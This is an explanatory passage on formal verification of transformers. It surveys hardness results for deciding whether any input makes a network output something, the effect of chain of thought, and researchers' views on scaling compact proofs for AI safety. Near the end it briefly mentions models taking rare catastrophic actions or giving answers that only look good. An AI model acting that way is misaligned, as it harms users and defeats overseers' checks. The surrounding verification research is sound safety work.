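Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied a more basic version of this question in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. They asked how hard it is to decide whether any input makes a given transformer output 1. They considered encoders, which read an input and give a single output without generating text. Most formal questions about a network involve this one. For example, checking that a spam filter never passes a message with certain keywords means checking whether any message with those keywords gets through.

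With no limit on input length, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every transformer. The proof uses tiling puzzles. Each puzzle has a set of tiles and rules for which tiles can be next to each other in a row and which can follow each other in a column. No algorithm can determine for every puzzle whether some triangle of tiles, of any size, starts and ends with the right tiles and breaks no rule.

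Sälzer and colleagues show how to build a four-layer transformer that checks a proposed solution to a tiling puzzle. The input lists the tiles row by row. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position in the list. The third layer compares each tile with the next one in its row and with the tile in the same column of the next row. The fourth collects the results. The transformer accepts only valid solutions, so an algorithm that could tell whether such a transformer accepts any input could also solve every tiling puzzle.

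The answer depends heavily on assumptions about precision and input length. In the table, hardmax attention divides attention equally among the positions tied for the highest score, while unique hard attention gives all of it to one of them. Real transformers use softmax, which spreads attention across positions and gives more to those with higher scores.

| Input length | Precision | Attention | Difficulty |
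|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited, or growing with the logarithm of the input length | Hardmax | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens | Any | Any class that includes the tiling transformers | NP-complete, relative to n |
| Unlimited | Fixed, with position codes that repeat | Softmax or hardmax | At most NEXPTIME |
| Unlimited | Fixed, with any position codes | Hardmax for the lower limit | Decidable, at least NEXPTIME |
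| Unlimited | Fixed | Unique hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a yes answer can take exponential time. EXPSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with exponential memory. The last row comes from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025).

The proof relies on counting. The input contains a series of binary numbers, such as 0000, 0001 and 0010, each followed by a symbol. Attention finds the previous number, and the network checks that the new one is larger by 1. When the numbers start again from zero, attention can find the previous occurrence of the same number, so the network can compare each symbol with the one above it in a grid with 2ᴺ columns. These checks are enough to verify every step of a computation that uses an exponential amount of memory.

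As a result, the shortest input that a fairly small transformer accepts may be at least 2^(2ᴺ) tokens long, even though the transformer's size grows only as a power of N. That is about 4 billion tokens for N = 5 and 2¹⁰²⁴ for N = 10. Tests on inputs of realistic length would miss every input that such a network accepts. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs is also EXPSPACE-complete. This is relevant to certificates that replace a network with a simpler stand-in, although those certificates only have to show that the two are close.

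These results restrict how short certificates can be as well as how easily they can be found. For the transformers in the last row, some true claims that a network accepts no input have no certificate of polynomial length. If every such claim had one, a computer could try all possible certificates using only polynomial memory, but some EXPSPACE problems provably need more than that. In the undecidable cases, no sound proof system can prove every true claim. If one could, an algorithm could settle every case by searching simultaneously for an accepted input and for a proof that none exists.

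A deployed model has a limited context length, so the second row of the table is the closest to practice. There, whether every true claim has a short certificate is again the question of whether NP equals coNP. (Sälzer and colleagues also give a harder-sounding NEXPTIME result for limited inputs, but it measures difficulty relative to the number of digits in n instead of n itself.)

The match with real models isn't exact even then. The hardness proofs of Sälzer and colleagues use hardmax and leave the softmax case open. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Sälzer and others that extends undecidability to softmax transformers without positional encodings, but it requires precision that is finite with no fixed limit, and real hardware has a fixed limit.

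### What long reasoning adds

Many current models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Without one, a transformer uses the same number of layers however hard the question is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place such transformers within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Checking a list of conditions is in this class because a circuit can check them all in parallel. The argument about puzzles in prompts therefore doesn't depend on a chain of thought.

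A chain of thought lets the model do work that has to happen in sequence. If the chain can be any length, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a 2021 construction by Pérez and others in which the transformer takes one generation step for each step of the machine. Each generation step records the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. Later steps can look back at this record to work out what the machine's memory contains.

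Earlier proofs that transformers are Turing-complete often assumed hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves it for softmax attention, with the help of information about the distance between tokens. No algorithm can determine, for every such model, whether any prompt leads to a certain output, because that would solve the halting problem, the undecidable problem of whether a given program ever finishes.

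Real chains of thought have a maximum length, so every true claim about them has a proof in principle. Long chains may still make certificates longer relative to brute force. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the prompt determines the whole chain, and the length of a brute-force proof grows roughly in proportion to the chain. A certificate that covers many prompts at once has to allow for small errors in the scores, and any error that changes one token can change everything after it. Suppose the top two tokens' scores are too close to tell apart at 1% of the steps in a 10,000-token chain. The certificate may then have to cover up to 2¹⁰⁰ continuations, while brute force follows one for each prompt.

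If the model samples tokens at random according to their scores, as deployed models often do, the claim has to be about probabilities. Exact enumeration then has to cover every possible chain for every prompt, so the brute-force proof also grows exponentially longer with the length of the chain. This would improve compression ratios even if the certificate got no shorter.

### Claims that could avoid the problem

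Hardness results rule out a method that works for every transformer and every claim. A certificate only has to prove one claim about one model, and Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability result leaves room for methods that sometimes fail to find an answer.

Some claims can be proved from a small part of the network. Suppose a developer wants a proof that a model will never output a certain token. In many models, normalization fixes the length of the final activations, at 40 for a model of GPT-2's width. If no row of the last matrix is longer than 5, every token's score must lie between −200 and 200. If the developer subtracts 1,000 from the forbidden token's score, that token will always score at least 600 below every other token. Checking the proof requires only the last matrix, which holds about 80 million of GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights, and the proof covers every prompt.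 The guarantee is weak, because the model can usually spell the same word with other tokens.

A proof about average accuracy can skip the hard prompts. If prompts with difficult puzzles make up 1% of the input distribution, counting them all as failures lowers the proven accuracy by only one percentage point. This doesn't help with a claim that something never happens, since a single prompt can make it false. The problem doesn't arise in this form for claims about a finite dataset, because brute force can check them by running the model once per item, without searching for an unknown input.

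Restricting the model can also make the problem easier. The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues requires attention to find the most recent matching position. If every layer attends only to earlier tokens and breaks ties in favor of the first match instead of the last, the difficulty falls from EXPSPACE to at most NEXPTIME. They suggest looking for other kinds of transformers that can't maintain large counters. It is unclear how much ability a language model would lose under such a restriction.

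A claim that sounds narrow can still be hard to prove. Gross gave Filan the example of proving that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Such a proof would also show that attackers can't run arbitrary code in the browser, because that code could print a document. Similarly, a proof that a language model never outputs a particular sentence might have to rule out every instruction, puzzle or trick that could lead to it.

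### Positions on scaling

Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models. They think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability scales, meaning whether researchers can understand large networks faithfully and in detail. They present compact proofs mainly as a way to measure that understanding, and argue that the difficulties with proofs are really difficulties with understanding networks.

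Their experiments offer some support for this. They count the numbers that an explanation leaves unspecified, which they call its unexplained dimensions. Brute force treats the network as a table with a separate score for each possible answer to each input, so it has 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions at k = 4 and 2¹²⁶ at k = 20. The cubic proof has about 2¹⁴ for both values of k, roughly the number of entries in its three main tables. Across the proof strategies they tested, those with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. They couldn't shorten the proof for the copying table, a part of the network whose workings they also didn't fully understand.

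Puzzles in prompts are a counterexample to the general claim, because someone could know exactly how a model evaluates a list of conditions and still have no short proof that a particular list has no solution. Structureless noise may be another counterexample. Better interpretability would then be necessary for compact proofs about large models but might not be enough.

Gross was more definite in early 2025, when he told Filan that he saw no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs for models that developers are willing to alter, although he expected the work to be very difficult. He was far more pessimistic about models as developers deploy them. The hardness results are compatible with both views. Altering a model can reduce noise and make its parts more regular, but it can't make puzzles in prompts easier unless the model also loses the ability to evaluate them.

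Filan doubted that a bound on average performance would help with the failures he worries about most, such as a rare catastrophic action or an answer that only looks good. Gross replied that a compact enough proof about even a weak stand-in for safety, such as another model's judgment that an output is safe, would be useful. People could study the proof to learn which parts of the model produce the behavior, and he hoped the same parts would matter for real safety. Filan said this makes the existence of a compact proof an extremely powerful assumption and that he was becoming much more pessimistic about getting one, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

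The Alignment Research Center turned from proofs to estimates, while Greenspan and colleagues still hope for worst-case guarantees. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers remain largely out of reach of practical verification tools, but encourage researchers to try established software verification methods on them.

Gross would rather prove things about what models produce, especially code. He told Filan that in a high-stakes system, it would be better to have a general model write a small program for the task than to put the model itself in a critical position. The program would take less computation to run and be easier to verify. A developer can also reject any program that comes without a proof and ask the model for another, whereas training sets a network's weights without regard to proofs.

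Proofs about code also have scaling problems. Gross said that verifying a program traditionally takes 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code. At that ratio, Linux, which has about 30 million lines of code, would need 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. Checking time can also grow much faster than the program. In his doctoral work, he estimated that one such check would take over 4 million years. He blamed almost all of this growth on inefficient proof assistants, which people can improve. He also thought that the AI models of early 2025 already reasoned well enough to write most ordinary proofs about software.

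Filan objected that many critical systems, such as piloting and air traffic control, still depend on people because nobody has written a program that does the job as well. An AI system that replaced those people might have to be just as hard to verify. Gross accepted that this was plausible. Even then, he would start by simplifying the model and working out the principles it uses, rather than trying to prove something about it as it stands. He would then have an AI write a new version from scratch that follows the same principles and is easier to prove things about.
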